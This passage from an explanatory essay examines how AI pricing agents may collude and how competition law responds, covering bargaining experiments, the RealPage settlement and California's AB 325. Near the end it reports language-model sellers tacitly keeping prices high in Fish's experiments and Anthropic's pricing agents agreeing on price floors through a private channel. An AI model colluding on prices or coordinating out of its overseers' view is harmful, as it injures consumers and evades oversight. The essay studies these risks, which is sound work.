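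In a separate experiment, two agents bartered several resources. With two resources, disclosing exact values lowered GPT-6 Sol's gains from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. With ten resources, when good trades were harder to find, disclosing exact values helped nine of the ten models and made almost no difference to GPT-6 Sol. A platform operator therefore can't choose one level of disclosure that suits every market and model.

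A mediator can use the details without giving them to the agents who are bargaining. When Erdogan and colleagues added a mediator that sought the largest total gain and needed both sides' consent, full information led to nearly optimal trades. The mediator would have to be trustworthy, because a firm that knows every seller's costs is also well placed to organise a cartel.

These auctions lasted only one round, and the agents lost gains from trade by bargaining too hard, not by forming a cartel. The results support limiting disclosure to make trade more efficient, but the auctions didn't test whether such limits prevent collusion.

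### Where competition law draws the line

Competition law treats research and pricing differently, much as supporters of coopetition recommend. Under the 1984 American law on research ventures, courts weigh a venture's benefits against its harms, and registered members who lose a case pay for the actual damage instead of three times as much. The European Union automatically exempts many joint research agreements, but competitors qualify only if their combined market share is at most 25%, so two firms that make up a whole market would need an individual assessment. An agreement that also fixes prices or limits sales loses the exemption.

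American courts condemn price-fixing agreements between rivals without weighing any benefits, but sellers that keep prices high without an agreement may not be breaking any law.

Pricing software can blur this distinction when rivals use the same supplier. The U.S. Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, for using confidential data from competing landlords to do so. If the landlords follow the recommendations, RealPage's role resembles that of the sellers' mediator. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, the company would have to

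- stop using competitors' confidential data when its software calculates a rent;
- stop training its models on data from active leases;
- stop surveying the market for confidential data to use in its recommendations;
- avoid discussing pricing strategies, or trends based on confidential data, with landlords in its meetings;
- accept a court-appointed monitor.

Rental Housing Journal's *RealPage Agrees to Proposed Justice Department Settlement Over Rent Price-Fixing* lists the first two terms, and the others come from the U.S. Department of Justice. Newsday reported that RealPage would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing. The deal still needed a judge's approval.

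The settlement limits the information available to the software, but landlords can still use the same supplier. A critic quoted by Common Dreams objected that "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing". Fish's experiments with language-model sellers support this concern, since the agents kept prices high when their only information about their rival was its prices, which any customer could see.

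California's *AB 325*, which covers public data too, makes it illegal to use or distribute a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. The definition, as quoted by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, covers any method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price or commercial term. The law also forbids coercing another business into adopting a price that such an algorithm recommends, and according to the law firm Pillsbury, this ban applies even without a conspiracy. The governor signed the law in October 2025, effective January 2026, and a companion law raised the penalties. New York has a narrower law about residential rents (Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, *AB 325 and SB 763*).

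An early draft of California's law would have banned pricing algorithms that rely on competitors' confidential data, but lawmakers dropped this provision. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) attributes the change to worries about overly broad legislation. By a hearing in July 2025, the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) described the bill as clarifying that the state's existing ban on price-fixing conspiracies covers common pricing algorithms. The final law still makes it easier to bring a case, because a complaint only has to make a conspiracy plausible. Federal courts generally also expect facts that exclude independent action, according to Morgan Lewis.

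Two shops that feed each other's public prices to the same language model might be using a common pricing algorithm, as California defines it. But they would probably not break California's law if they had no agreement and neither coerced the other. Anthropic's pricing agents, which agreed on price floors through a private channel, come closer to what the law forbids, although a court would have to decide whether programs can form an agreement on their owners' behalf.

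Penalties triggered by market signals wouldn't require proof of an agreement, so they could apply to sellers that collude without one. But they could also punish sellers that don't collude. In the worked market, the price is 4 above cost when self-interested sellers compete and 6 above cost when they form a cartel. A regulator that can't estimate demand and costs would struggle to tell these cases apart.
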